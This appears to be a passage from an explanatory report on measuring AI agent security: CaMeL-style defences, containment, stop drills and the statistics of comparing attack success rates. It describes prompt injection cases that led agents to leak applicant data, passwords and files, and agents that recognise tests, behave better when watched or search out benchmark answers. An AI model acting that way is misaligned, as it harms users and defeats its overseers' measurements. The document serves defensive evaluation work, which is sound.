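Most limits apply to actions the agent has already chosen. CaMeL, which Debenedetti and others proposed in 2025, instead fixes the possible actions before the agent reads any outside text. A planning model sees the user's request and descriptions of the tools, but nothing the tools return. It writes a short program containing every step the task may need. A second model, which has no tools, extracts values such as amounts from emails and web pages. The interpreter that runs the program records where each value came from, and can use that record to check each tool call against a policy before making it. Hidden text in an invoice can't add a payment to the program, though it may corrupt a value the program uses.

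CaMeL's protection can fail when several agents that use it work together. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) built a system of three CaMeL agents, one that read a database, one that sent messages, and one that coordinated the other two. The coordinator included text from the database in its request to the messaging agent, which treated the whole request as instructions from its user. As a result, text planted in the database made the messaging agent email job applicants' details to an outsider.

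Multi-CaMeL gives agents separate channels for instructions and data. Its interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output. Its developers tested it on a version of AgentDojo that divides the tools among specialist agents, with 949 attacks per model.

| Model | Attack success, no CaMeL | CaMeL on each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
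| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average | 12.9% | 0.2% | 0.0% |

Putting CaMeL on each agent accounted for nearly all of the reduction in successful attacks. Of the 4,745 attacks, about nine still succeeded, and Multi-CaMeL stopped those. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack without either defence, so its results provide no evidence about either design.

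Peters-Gill and colleagues used AssetOpsBench, a separate benchmark of industrial maintenance tasks, to measure how much the defences reduced task success. Individual CaMeL's success rate was 21.6 percentage points lower than that of unprotected agents, and Multi-CaMeL's was a further 3.2 points lower, a total drop of about 25 points. For the two strongest models, the total drop was about 14 points.

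The 0% means that none of the benchmark's fixed attacks achieved its goal against agents arranged in a hierarchy. With 949 attacks per model, the true rate for attacks of this kind could still be as high as 0.4%. The result leaves out several other risks:

- The researchers did not test attackers who adapt to the design.
- They set no policies on what data the tools could receive, so nothing prevented the misuse of corrupted values.
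- Outside text can still determine which of the planned steps the program takes. If the program pays any invoice marked "approved", a thief only has to write that word.
- The interpreter misses some indirect dependencies between values, so the software is weaker than the design.
- The guarantee does not extend to agents that talk to each other as equals.

Corrupted values are a serious risk for the invoice assistant. If its program pays whatever account the invoice lists, a thief only has to change the account number. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) tested 108 attacks that falsify data instead of giving orders. They succeeded 49.1% of the time without CaMeL and 25.0% of the time with CaMeL but no policies. Normal policies lowered the success rate only to 23.1%, because the software failed to track where some values came from. A strict mode that also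 tracked indirect dependencies lowered it to 0%.

Strict checks can make the agent much less useful. In *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), CaMeL with policy checks completed only 18 of 48 runs of AgentDojo's banking tasks. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports that CaMeL stopped all 629 attacks in the original AgentDojo but completed only 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks, compared with 59 for SecureClaw's own design. Results also depend on the set-up. Peters-Gill and colleagues had to describe the format of every tool's output in advance, because the planning model never receives an example.

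### Anthropic's experience with containing Claude

Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (May 2026) describes how limits on an agent's environment have worked in products. Anthropic treats risk as the likelihood of a failure combined with the damage it could do. Better models and safeguards have reduced the likelihood, but the possible damage grows as agents get more access. Anthropic therefore recommends limiting the agent's environment first and then improving the model's behaviour.

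Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, originally asked for permission before each risky step, and users approved about 93% of the requests. Anthropic found that people paid less attention as the requests piled up. The approval rate alone doesn't prove this, because most requests may have deserved approval. An evaluator could measure attention directly by planting requests that users should refuse. Anthropic cut the number of requests by 84% by confining the agent's file and network access.

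In an internal Anthropic exercise in February 2026, a tester tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a prompt with a hidden request to send out stored passwords. Claude complied in 24 of 25 runs (96%). Because the instruction came from the user, the model's defences detected nothing unusual. Anthropic concluded that only limits on file access and outgoing traffic would have helped. The 96% rate is for one successful prompt, not for attacks in general.

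An agent can also leak data through destinations it is allowed to reach. A product called Cowork allowed traffic only to approved destinations, including Anthropic's own service. An outside researcher showed that planted instructions could make the agent upload files to someone else's account on that service. Anthropic closed the gap by checking whose account each request used. A containment test should therefore cover everything the agent can do at a permitted destination, because a test that checked only whether other destinations were blocked would have given Cowork a perfect score.

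Cowork's isolation also hid the agent's activity from customers' security software. Administrators can retrieve logs afterwards, but Anthropic acknowledges that this is not the same as live monitoring. Isolating an agent can therefore slow the response when it misbehaves, and a company that does so should remeasure how long it takes to detect anomalous behaviour.

### Estimating harm with and without a cap

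For an agent that is already causing harm, a simple estimate is:

harm = harm per action × actions per minute × minutes to detect and contain, up to any hard limit

On Monday, each theft took $8,400 and one happened every 20 minutes, so the company was losing $420 a minute. Detection took 90 minutes and containment took another 20. The estimated loss is therefore $420 × 110, or $46,200. The actual loss was $50,400, because the first payment went out at the start of the first 20-minute interval.

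Suppose the payment software lets the assistant pay out at most $20,000 a day. The table also shows what happens if the ten emails arrive a minute apart. In every row, the assistant can pay out no more than the emails' total of $84,000.

| Emails arrive | Minutes to detect and contain | Estimated loss without a cap | With a $20,000 cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every 20 minutes | 110 | $46,200 | $20,000 |
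| Every 20 minutes | 60 | $25,200 | $20,000 |
| Every 20 minutes | 30 | $12,600 | $12,600 |
| Every minute | 110 | $84,000 | $20,000 |
| Every minute | 5 | $42,000 | $20,000 |

The cap limits the loss once the time to detect and contain exceeds the cap divided by the loss per minute. For Monday's emails, that is $20,000 / $420, or about 48 minutes. Any slower response costs the same $20,000, so cutting the time from 110 minutes to 60 saves nothing. Below 48 minutes, each minute saved prevents $420 of loss. When the emails arrive a minute apart, the threshold falls to 2.4 minutes. Few companies can respond that fast, so the cap is worth more than almost any improvement in detection.

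The real loss under the cap would be $16,800, because a third payment would exceed the limit. Containment by design would be 80%. Containment by response would be 0%, because the second payment went out at 09:32, long before anyone noticed. Staff would have responded no worse than before, but the cap would have left no further losses for them to prevent that day. The refused third payment could also trigger an alarm at 09:52, 50 minutes before the bookkeeper raised one.

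A daily cap resets at midnight, so an attacker with enough invoices could take up to $20,000 every day until somebody noticed. The cap also applies to legitimate payments, so a company that normally pays suppliers $60,000 a day would have most of those payments blocked. For that company, a separate cap on payments to new accounts would work better.

Average response times can mislead when losses are capped. If half of incidents last 20 minutes and half last 200, the average is 110 minutes, which gives an estimated loss of $20,000 per incident. But the shorter incidents cost $8,400 each and the longer ones $20,000, for an average of $14,200. The evaluator should therefore calculate the loss for each incident before averaging.

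The estimate also assumes that every action does equal harm. If the first action leaks a password, stopping the agent a minute later may prevent little of the harm.

### Who is harmed, and whether it can be undone

Besides costing the company money, a hijacked agent may leave a supplier unpaid or leak a customer's details. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Who Pays the Price?*, introduced StakeBench to measure who is harmed when attackers hijack shopping agents. It covers 12 kinds of harm to users, sellers or the shopping platform, from unwanted purchases to manipulated ratings. The researchers ran 264 attacks three times on each of four agents, for a total of 3,168 runs. Each agent combined one of two browser systems with either GPT-5 or Gemini 2.5 Flash. Indirect injections succeeded in 42% to 69% of runs.

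| Target of the indirect injection | Attack succeeded (NanoBrowser / BrowserUse) | User's task disrupted (NanoBrowser / BrowserUse) |
|---|---|---|
| User | 50% / 50% | 19% / 19% |
| Seller | 60% / 57% | 35% / 39% |

When attackers targeted the user, they succeeded in about half of runs but disrupted the user's task in only 19%. So in at least 31% of runs, the attack worked while the user's task went ahead normally.

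Wang and colleagues also found that most attacks harmed the platform, but this is largely because they classed every indirect attack on a user or seller as harming the platform too. StakeBench counts harmful outcomes without measuring their size, so a $5 purchase and a $500 one score the same. For the invoice assistant, the evaluator should record who bears each loss, how large it is, and how much the company can recover.

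Some damage can be undone if the system saves a copy first. *Parallax* does this before changing or deleting local files, but it can't recall a sent email or reverse an action in someone else's system. By default it keeps 100 copies for up to 30 days, so it couldn't undo a mistake discovered two months later. Irreversible actions need checks beforehand, and the Frontier Model Forum recommends asking the user to confirm them. An evaluator can separately report the share of remaining harm caused by irreversible actions, since faster detection can only prevent further ones.

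### Partial containment

Stopping one part of a system may leave others running. *The Law of Stop* (2026) says that pending actions can continue after a halt, that completed changes remain, and that an effective stop may require several companies to act at once. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) adds that stopping an agent may also require stopping each agent it has delegated work to. It also cites NVIDIA's statement that its Sentry hardware can quarantine an agent within milliseconds if it tries to leave its boundary. That figure applies only to attempts to leave the boundary, and the quarantine would not have helped on Monday, when the assistant was using a tool it had permission to use.

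Cancelled instructions can persist too. *Revoked but Still Authoritative* (2026) tested agents whose stored memory still returned a policy that their owner had revoked. With a guardrail that refused dangerous commands, agents ran the dangerous tool in 62 of 360 trials, the same rate as with no defence. Two controls that kept the revoked policy from reaching the agent worked. The study also tested whether a second agent would repeat the action after reading the first one's notes. A report on containment should therefore list what is still active after the stop, including queued payments, valid passwords, other agents and stored instructions.

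### Stop drills

A company can find out whether its off switch works by using it. In a stop drill, staff start a harmless task on a test copy of the system, stop it at an unannounced moment, and record everything that happens afterwards. Khan (2026), in *Stop Means Stop*, gives four conditions that such a drill can check:

- While a run waits for approval, none of its controlled actions takes effect.
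- A rejected action never takes effect.
- When a run resumes, no action takes effect twice.
- Once the system reports that a run has stopped, nothing more takes effect.

Khan tested six widely used frameworks for running agents, and none fully met these conditions. Five can request approval before an action, but all five let another action run while the request was pending. In 1,000 randomly generated workflows on one framework, this happened with all 577 actions scheduled alongside an approval request. With live models, it happened in 215 of 1,200 runs. On more natural customer-service tasks, the models usually made one change at a time, so a company could use such a framework for months without seeing the fault. Khan's fix, a separate gate that every action must pass, blocked all the measured violations.

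A drill should distinguish a stop the software enforces from one that depends on the agent's cooperation. *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?* (2026) tests cooperation by sending a halt message after an agent's first or second command and counting any further commands. A control group gets no message, which confirms that the agent would otherwise have carried on. A hijacked agent may ignore such a message, so the company also needs to test the software-enforced stop on an agent that keeps trying to act.

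For the invoice assistant, the drill should begin with the bookkeeper's phone call, because on Monday most of the time to contain was spent waiting for an administrator. Staff would record when the call, the order to stop and the last payment occurred, and how many payments followed the order. They would also check the accounts. The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to halt "in a safe state", and an assistant that stops after paying an invoice but before recording the payment could cause somebody to pay it again. Twenty successful drills would still be consistent with a switch that fails 14% of the time, so the company should keep running them, particularly after it changes the agent's tools.

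## Comparing figures from different systems

In September 2026, OpenAI reported an attack success rate (ASR) of 8.5% for GPT-6 Astra in Gray Swan's test of indirect prompt injection. *FrontierBreach*, a leaderboard from the AI security company PromptArmor, lists 7.6% for the same model. The two tests have little in common except the models, so the similar figures don't show that independent tests agree.

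| | Gray Swan's test, reported by OpenAI | PromptArmor |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 8.5% | 7.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 27.0% | 33.3% |
| Attempts | At least one success in 15 | Labelled "k=5" |
| Attacks | 1,810 selected from public competitions in early 2026 | Software-generated, modelled on real attack chains |
| Agent's work | Coding, using tools, operating a computer | Long professional tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio |
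| Model settings | Safeguards on | Medium reasoning effort |

The label "k=5" could mean that an attack counts as successful if any of five tries works, or that the success rate is an average over five runs. If it is an average, PromptArmor's attacks succeeded almost as often in one try as Gray Swan's did in 15.

Other differences can change a rate just as much, including the agent software, how success is checked, the attacker's goal and access, the test date, and whether the model can carry out the attacker's task at all.

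Mixing figures from different tests is most misleading when a buyer uses them to rank models. Google's Gemini 4 Argon looks about half as vulnerable as GPT-6 Astra if a buyer compares PromptArmor's figure of 4.3% for Gemini with OpenAI's figure of 8.5% for Astra. On PromptArmor's test, the two models scored 4.3% and 7.6%, with margins of error of 2.9 and 3.8 percentage points, so the difference could be chance.

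### Whether rankings survive a change of injection surface

Even when one team tests every model in the same way, the ranking may hold only for that kind of attack. In *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks*, Sakib, Haque and colleagues (2026) ran 13 models through AgentDojo's four environments and changed only where the injected text appeared. They put the same text either at the end of a tool's output, as in most tests, or in the tool's description, which the model reads before it selects a tool.

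The table shows five of the models, with each model's rank in brackets (1 is the most resistant). The rates are averages over the four environments.

| Model | Text in tool output | Text in tool description |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.0% (1) | 29.4% (6) |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 8.8% (2) | 74.6% (13) |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 32.3% (5) | 4.7% (1) |
| GPT-4.1 | 54.9% (12) | 6.8% (3) |
| Mistral Large | 61.6% (13) | 53.6% (12) |

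Of the 78 pairs of models, 35 (45%) swapped order between tool outputs and tool descriptions. Two unrelated rankings would disagree on about half of all pairs, so a model's rank on tool outputs was almost no use for predicting its rank on tool descriptions. Gemini 3 Flash accounts for 11 of the swaps. Without it, 24 of the remaining 66 pairs (36%) still swap.

The exact percentage is less certain than the general result. Some pairs of models were nearly tied, such as Llama 3.3 70B and Mistral Small, which were within half a point on tool outputs, so their order there could easily be chance. Sakib and colleagues also ran five of the models on 403 cases and the other eight on only 175, so part of the difference between models may come from the cases. Neither problem affects the comparison of the two conditions for a single model, and a rise from 8.8% to 74.6% is far too large to be chance.

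Testing only tool outputs hides a large risk in some models but not all. The riskier of the two conditions was on average 9.1 points higher than tool outputs alone, but the median difference was 1.4 points, because Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.4 account for most of the average. Sakib and colleagues also used results from three environments to predict which condition would be riskier in the fourth, and were right 77% of the time. That is a modest improvement on always choosing tool outputs, which would have been right 65% of the time because they were at least as risky in 34 of the 52 combinations of model and environment.

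The ranking a buyer needs depends on its threat model. The thief in the invoice example can send emails but can't edit the descriptions of the assistant's tools, so the company should choose a model by its results on tool outputs. If the company later installs tools written by outsiders, it will also need the ranking for tool descriptions.

#### Changing one thing at a time

*Measuring Indirect Prompt Injection in AI Agents* (Salbego, 2026) presents a method from a study of 14 models that isolates one variable at a time and uses adaptive attacks. The article appeared in October on eSecurity Planet, a trade news site, so buyers should see the counts behind any ranking before relying on it.

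Isolating a variable is the right way to find out what caused a difference, but it can miss effects that appear only when variables are combined. Sakib and colleagues tested a defence that repeats the user's request to the model, using three models in the banking environment. The defence lowered the ASR for tool outputs from 18.1% to 10.4%, but the ASR for tool descriptions rose from 51.1% to 54.6%. An evaluator who had measured only the first three of these rates might have expected a similar drop for descriptions, to about 43%.

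A filter that withheld some tools from the agent brought both rates to zero, but it also cut the share of ordinary tasks completed from 64.6% to 27.1%. To compare defences, an evaluator has to test each one everywhere the attacker can write and measure utility each time.

### How many cases a comparison needs

Suppose an agent faces 100 independent attacks and resists them all. If the true success rate is p, the chance of seeing no successes is (1 − p)^100. When p is 3%, that chance is about 5%, so a true rate of 3% is barely plausible. The 3/n limit for false alarms comes from the same calculation.

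Telling two low rates apart takes many more cases. The usual formula for the number of cases per system is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the true rates. The 1.96 keeps the chance of reporting a nonexistent difference to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. For rates of 1% and 2%, the result is 7.84 × 0.0295 / 0.0001, or about 2,300 cases for each system.

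| True rates | Cases needed per system |
|---|---|
| 10% and 20% | 200 |
| 5% and 10% | 430 |
| 1% and 2% | 2,300 |
| 0.1% and 0.2% | 23,500 |

In every row, one system is twice as vulnerable as the other. As models improve, a test that once easily separated them becomes too small to do so. AgentDojo's 949 cases can't reliably distinguish an attack success rate of 1% from one of 2%.

#### Related cases count for fewer

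The formula assumes that cases are independent. Many tests create cases by combining a few tasks with a few attacks, so one weakness can produce dozens of successful attacks. If cases come in groups of m, and results within a group have a correlation of r, the evaluator should divide the number of cases by 1 + (m − 1)r. With 2,300 cases in groups of ten and a correlation of 0.3, the divisor is 3.7, so the test provides only about as much evidence as 620 independent cases.

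PromptArmor's published margins of error could be too small if its results include repeated runs of the same cases. All 22 rates on the leaderboard fit a whole number of successes out of 210, which could mean 210 separate cases or 42 cases run five times each. For GPT-6 Astra, 210 independent results would give a margin of about 3.6 points, close to the published 3.8. But if there were 42 cases and every repeat gave the same result, the margin would be about 8 points, and it would be hard to distinguish GPT-6 Astra from any of the other five models at the top.

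Sakib and colleagues found that testing each model in the condition predicted to be riskier raised the measured attack success rate (ASR) by 6.6 points over 52 results. Because those results came from only 13 models, the researchers resampled whole models instead of single results. This gave a 95% confidence interval of −1.5 to 18.2 points, so the true increase could be zero.

#### Using the same cases for both systems

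An evaluator who runs two systems on the same cases can compare them case by case. Suppose attacks succeed against assistant A in 20 of 1,000 cases and against assistant B in 10. If the assistants were tested on separate samples, the difference could be chance (p = 0.07). But if they were tested on the same cases and both failed in eight of them, then only A failed in 12 cases and only B failed in two. If the assistants were equally vulnerable, a split at least as uneven as 12 to 2 would occur only about 1% of the time.

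Two models can differ significantly even when their margins of error overlap, so the overlap check that readers often use is too strict. The margins for Gemini 4 Carbon (2.4% ± 2.2) and GPT-6 Astra (7.6% ± 3.8) overlap slightly, but the difference of 5.2 points has a margin of about 4.1, so it is probably real if the 210 results are independent. Comparing many models also produces false differences. A leaderboard of 22 models has 231 pairs, and about 12 of them would appear to differ at the usual 5% threshold even if all the models were equally vulnerable.

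Averages also don't show how much results vary between runs. *Measuring Security Without Fooling Ourselves* (Abdelnabi, Hicks and colleagues, 2026) recommends running each task several times and reporting the variance, the worst result and how often serious failures occur. If the invoice assistant empties the account in one run in 50, that matters more than a small difference in the average.

### Attacks collected against older models

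The source of the attacks can favour one system over another. OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra on a fixed set of jailbreaks that attacking models had written to defeat earlier GPT models. The earlier models did worse than Astra, which OpenAI notes was expected. OpenAI took half of the prompts from an attacker it had not used in training, to check that Astra had not just learned to resist the attackers it trained against.

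Testing a new model only on attacks that succeeded against an old one can make the new model look safer when it isn't. Suppose testers try 1,000 attacks on the old model, each with a 10% chance of working, and keep the 100 that work. The old model failed on all 100, but a new model that is equally vulnerable will fail on only about ten, so it will seem ten times safer. The testers can correct this error by running the attacks on the old model again, since it too will fail on about ten. But if people wrote the attacks to exploit the old model's particular weaknesses, the comparison will still be biased against it.

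Tests of security products have a similar problem. AMTSO's *Guidelines for Testing of Agentic Security Products* (2026), a draft from an association of antivirus companies and testing laboratories, recommends normally counting an attack only if it can succeed with the product switched off. Otherwise the product could get credit for stopping an attack that would have failed anyway. But this rule makes the set of attacks depend on the underlying model. A filter used with a resistant model is tested only on the attacks that get past that model, which may also be the hardest for the filter to recognise. Anyone comparing two filters should therefore test them on the same model.

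It also matters whether the model or the filter stopped an attack. Suppose an agent faces 100 attacks, the model refuses 70, the filter blocks 20 of the other 30, and 10 succeed. Together they stop 90% of the attacks, but the filter stops only 67% of those that get past the model. If the same filter is paired with a weaker model that refuses only 10 attacks, and again blocks two thirds of the rest, 30 attacks will succeed. AMTSO recommends recording the model's refusals separately from what the product detects or prevents.

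### Models that recognise a test

A test can rank two models in the wrong order if one recognises tests more often than the other and behaves better when it does. Suppose attacks succeed 0.1% of the time against either model when it suspects a test, but otherwise succeed 5% of the time against model A and 3% against model B. If A suspects a test much more often than B, A can get the better score even though it is more vulnerable when it doesn't suspect one.

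| | Runs in which it suspects a test | ASR in the test | ASR at work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 80% | 1.1% | 5% |
| Model B | 10% | 2.7% | 3% |

Model A looks more than twice as safe in the test, but it is the more dangerous one to deploy.

Evaluators mostly have to rely on what a model writes to find out whether it suspects a test. OpenAI uses "metagaming" for a model's reasoning about how someone will grade, reward or monitor it, and "oversight gaming" for acting on that reasoning in a way that undermines what the test result should mean. OpenAI revised its system card in September to emphasise that it measures only the metagaming that a model writes down. GPT-6 Astra reveals less in its reasoning than GPT-5.6 Sol, so the true gap in test awareness between them could be larger than the one OpenAI measured in simulated coding work.

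An agent that recognises a test can also look up the answers. Abdelnabi and colleagues describe agents taking BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information online. After working through about 30 million tokens, the agents began to recognise the test and searched the web for its specification. Abdelnabi and colleagues suggest planting canaries, which are random hidden values that an honest agent would have no reason to read. If an agent repeats one, the evaluator should not trust that agent's score.

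For prompt injection, an evaluator can at least remove obvious clues that the agent is being tested, such as a simulated company accounts mailbox that holds only five emails, all addressed to "test user". The evaluator could also mix records of test runs with records of real work and ask people or another model to pick out the tests. If they can, the agent probably can too. Reporting the ASR separately for runs in which the agent mentioned a test also helps, although it misses suspicions that the agent doesn't write down.

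### When a test becomes too easy

A test is saturated when most current systems score so close to the maximum that it can no longer distinguish between them. OpenAI has dropped two of its prompt injection tests, "Connectors" and "Search and Function-Calling", for this reason. In another test, which measures whether a user can override higher-priority instructions, GPT-6 Astra resisted 99.99% of attacks. Showing that a model that resisted 99.97% was worse would take about 78,000 independent cases per model. Well before a test reached that many cases, the judge's scoring mistakes could outnumber real failures.

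Agents can remain vulnerable to prompt injection even when they saturate a benchmark. Attacks on GPT-5.4 succeeded 0% of the time when Sakib and colleagues put the injected text in tool outputs, but 29.4% of the time when they put it in tool descriptions. A low attack success rate on an old test may show only that developers have trained their models on that kind of attack.

Replacing a test makes it harder to compare models over time. OpenAI warns that scores from earlier system cards are generally not directly comparable with new ones, because its policies, graders, datasets and tests change. Comparing old and new models within one table is safer, but an older model's results may come from a later version than the one OpenAI first released. OpenAI corrected GPT-6 Astra's scores on a set of health tests almost three weeks after publication because of a configuration error, so anyone quoting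 a figure should give the date of the published version they took it from.

Abdelnabi and colleagues propose running security tests like a consumer price index, which has to account for changes in what people buy. Their index would use a representative set of tasks that testers update regularly. They also suggest keeping a stable set for comparison over time alongside a changing set based on recent attacks. To join old and new results into one series, the evaluator has to run at least one system on both the outgoing and the incoming tasks. Suppose attacks on a model succeed 2% of the time on the old tasks and 10% on the new ones. The increase is clearly due to the tasks, so a 6% success rate against a later model on the new tasks is an improvement, even though it is higher than 2%.

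### Why detection times are harder still to compare

Two companies can run the same detector on the same agent and report detection times that are 15 hours apart. Suppose the software raises every alert at once. One company has somebody on duty at all hours, and the other reads alerts only from nine to five on weekdays. A week of office hours leaves four gaps of 16 hours and one of 64, so an alert that arrives at a random moment waits on average:

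(4 × 16² / 2 + 64² / 2) / 168 = 15.2 hours

A faster detector would do almost nothing for the company that keeps office hours.

Poor logging can make a company's detection look faster than it is. Suppose one company logs every payment as it happens and another logs only a daily total. The second company may have no trace of a theft until the evening. If both measure time to detect from the first observable trace, the second can report a shorter time even though it noticed the theft hours later. Measuring from the first harmful action avoids this, but it requires records that show when that action took place.

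Public benchmarks exist for attack success rates, but most published detection times come from single incidents. The standards now in draft would not change this. *Security Evaluation Benchmark for AI Agents* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proposes 55 measures, all of them pass rates. AMTSO's list of minimum contents for a test report includes the delay that a product adds to normal work, but not the time from the start of an attack to its detection.

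A shared set of recorded agent runs, in which the start of the anomalous behaviour is known, would make detection times easier to compare. Every vendor could replay the same runs and report how long its software took to detect the behaviour and how many false alarms it raised. The comparison would cover only the software, so each company would still have to measure how long its own staff take to respond to alerts. It would also be fair only if every detector could learn what is normal from the same earlier runs.

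### Composite scores

A composite score combines several results into one number, which makes systems easy to rank, but the ranking depends partly on how those results are weighted. *AgentShield Benchmark* compares seven products that filter attacks on agents. Each product's score is its average over categories such as prompt injection and data theft, minus a penalty of 40 × (share of legitimate requests blocked)^1.3.

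StackOne Defender is third with 79.8 points and Lakera Guard is fourth with 79.4. Lakera Guard did better in all six attack categories, but it blocked 41.5% of legitimate requests, compared with 27.7% for StackOne Defender. The next table shows the effect of changing the 40 in the formula.

| Multiplier in the penalty | StackOne Defender | Lakera Guard |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no penalty) | 87.3 | 92.2 |
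| 20 | 83.6 | 85.8 |
| 36 | 80.6 | 80.7 |
| 40 (published) | 79.8 | 79.4 |
| 60 | 76.0 | 73.0 |

Cutting the penalty by a tenth would reverse the order. There is no correct multiplier, because the harm from blocking a legitimate request depends on the company. Chance could also reverse the order. The test included 65 legitimate requests, and blocking one more would have lowered StackOne Defender's score to 79.3.

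A composite score can hide a serious weakness. Han and colleagues score an agent in four areas and let testers adjust the weights to suit the agent. An agent called Hermes scored 28.6 for its model, 7.4 for interaction, 96.7 for operation and 91.7 for basic security. Weights of 23%, 25%, 25% and 27% give a total of 57.3. Any agent below 60 is in the high-risk band and must be taken offline immediately. Weights of 20%, 20%, 30% and 30% give 63.7, which is in the medium-risk band, even though Hermes scored zero on defence against indirect injection. A separate rule keeps agents with high-risk defects out of the medium band, but a buyer who saw only the total would not know about the defect.

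The other agent Han and colleagues tested, OpenClaw, scored 15.5, but this total is not comparable with Hermes's. They used 16 measures for OpenClaw and 38 for Hermes, and some measures with the same name involved different tests. For example, "hallucination mitigation" tested whether OpenClaw noticed that a requested file was not what the user had described, but whether Hermes resisted encoded malicious instructions.

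OpenClaw's total also seems to be wrong. Both results listed for its model are zero, but the calculation gives that area 25 points. With zero points there, the total would be 9.8. Chen's slides on the same scheme, *Security Evaluation Benchmark for AI Agents*, give totals of 9.09 for OpenClaw and 57.06 for Hermes, with weights that add up to 102%. Anyone given a composite score should ask for the results behind it and redo the sum.

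### Attempts at common ground

Shared arenas, such as Gray Swan's public competition, let many developers test their models on the same scenarios. An arena attracts more attackers than most companies could hire, but the models don't all face the same attacks, because participants spend more effort on some models than on others.

Open test code lets others repeat exactly the same attacks. CAISI, part of the US standards agency NIST, has published an extended version of AgentDojo that fixes bugs in the original scenarios and adds new goals for the attacker, such as running a program from an untrusted address, stealing all of a user's cloud files, and sending a tailored phishing email to everyone the user is due to meet. CAISI also recommends looking at each goal separately, because an average gives an innocuous email the same weight as a ransom demand. A drawback of such improvements is that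 "AgentDojo" now refers to several different sets of cases.

UK AISI's *AgentThreatBench*, another open test, scores utility and security separately. It covers only two of the ten categories in the OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications, a widely used list of risks to agents.

The two proposed standards are at an early stage. AMTSO's guidelines are version 0.1, dated 18 June 2026 and published for review. They distinguish six outcomes, from an attack that the product prevented to one whose outcome the tester can't determine. An alert raised only after the data has left counts as detection but not prevention, which would stop a vendor from reporting late alerts as blocked attacks.

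Han and colleagues' scheme is a first draft that four China Mobile employees submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops technical standards for the internet. It is dated 5 July 2026 and expires on 6 January 2027 unless they update or replace it. The IETF treats such drafts as work in progress, not as standards. Han and colleagues addressed it to the IETF's group on benchmarking methods, whose charter covers benchmarks for network devices, systems and services, according to *Benchmarking Methodology (bmwg) Internet Drafts*. The group may decide that AI agents are outside its scope.

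The draft still has some sensible rules. It counts a case as a failure if the agent doesn't respond in time, which prevents a slow or interrupted agent from looking safe. Han and colleagues also warn that a score for one version doesn't show for certain how the rest of a product line would perform, and they ask testers to publish the test conditions with the score.

### The minimum a report should state

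AMTSO's list of what a test report should contain is the best starting point, but it is for security products. A report on an agent also needs the number of attacker attempts, the time to detection and the results of containment. The table gives a full list, with invented entries for the invoice assistant.

| What to state | Example |
|---|---|
| Who ran the test and who paid for it | The company's own security team |
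| Model and version, agent software, tools, permissions, safeguards and dates | Named model and version; email, register and payment tools; no injection filter; 1–5 December 2026 |
| The attacker's goal, access, knowledge and number of attempts | Payment to a thief's account; email only; 300 practice attempts on a copy, then one per scored case |
| Where the attacks came from, and how varied they are | Written in November for this assistant; four distinct strategies |
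| Number of cases, how they are related, and version of the test | 200 cases from 20 tasks and 10 goals; version 3 |
| Success check, and treatment of refusals and unfinished runs | Payment appears in the ledger; 30 unfinished runs listed separately |
| Attack success as counts, with a confidence interval | 12 of 200 (6%; 3.5% to 10.2% if the cases are independent); email opened in 150 |
| Ordinary tasks completed, with and without attacks | 18 of 20 without; 168 of 200 with |
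| Rule violations and needless requests, out of the opportunities for each | 4 of 15 large payments lacked approval; 2 of 3 small ones prompted a needless request |
| Time to detect, with the onset, undetected cases, false alarms and staffing | Median 9 hours from the first forbidden payment; 4 of 10 cases undetected; 4 false alarms a day; staff on duty 9 to 5 on weekdays |
| Harm prevented by limits and by stopping the agent | 0% by limits; 40% of the rest by stopping it |
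| Signs that the agent recognised the test | Mentioned a test in 3 of 200 runs |
| What the test left out | Poisoned tool descriptions; attacks through stored memory |

If the evaluator publishes the result of each run, readers can compare two systems case by case and check whether a few tasks account for most of the failures.
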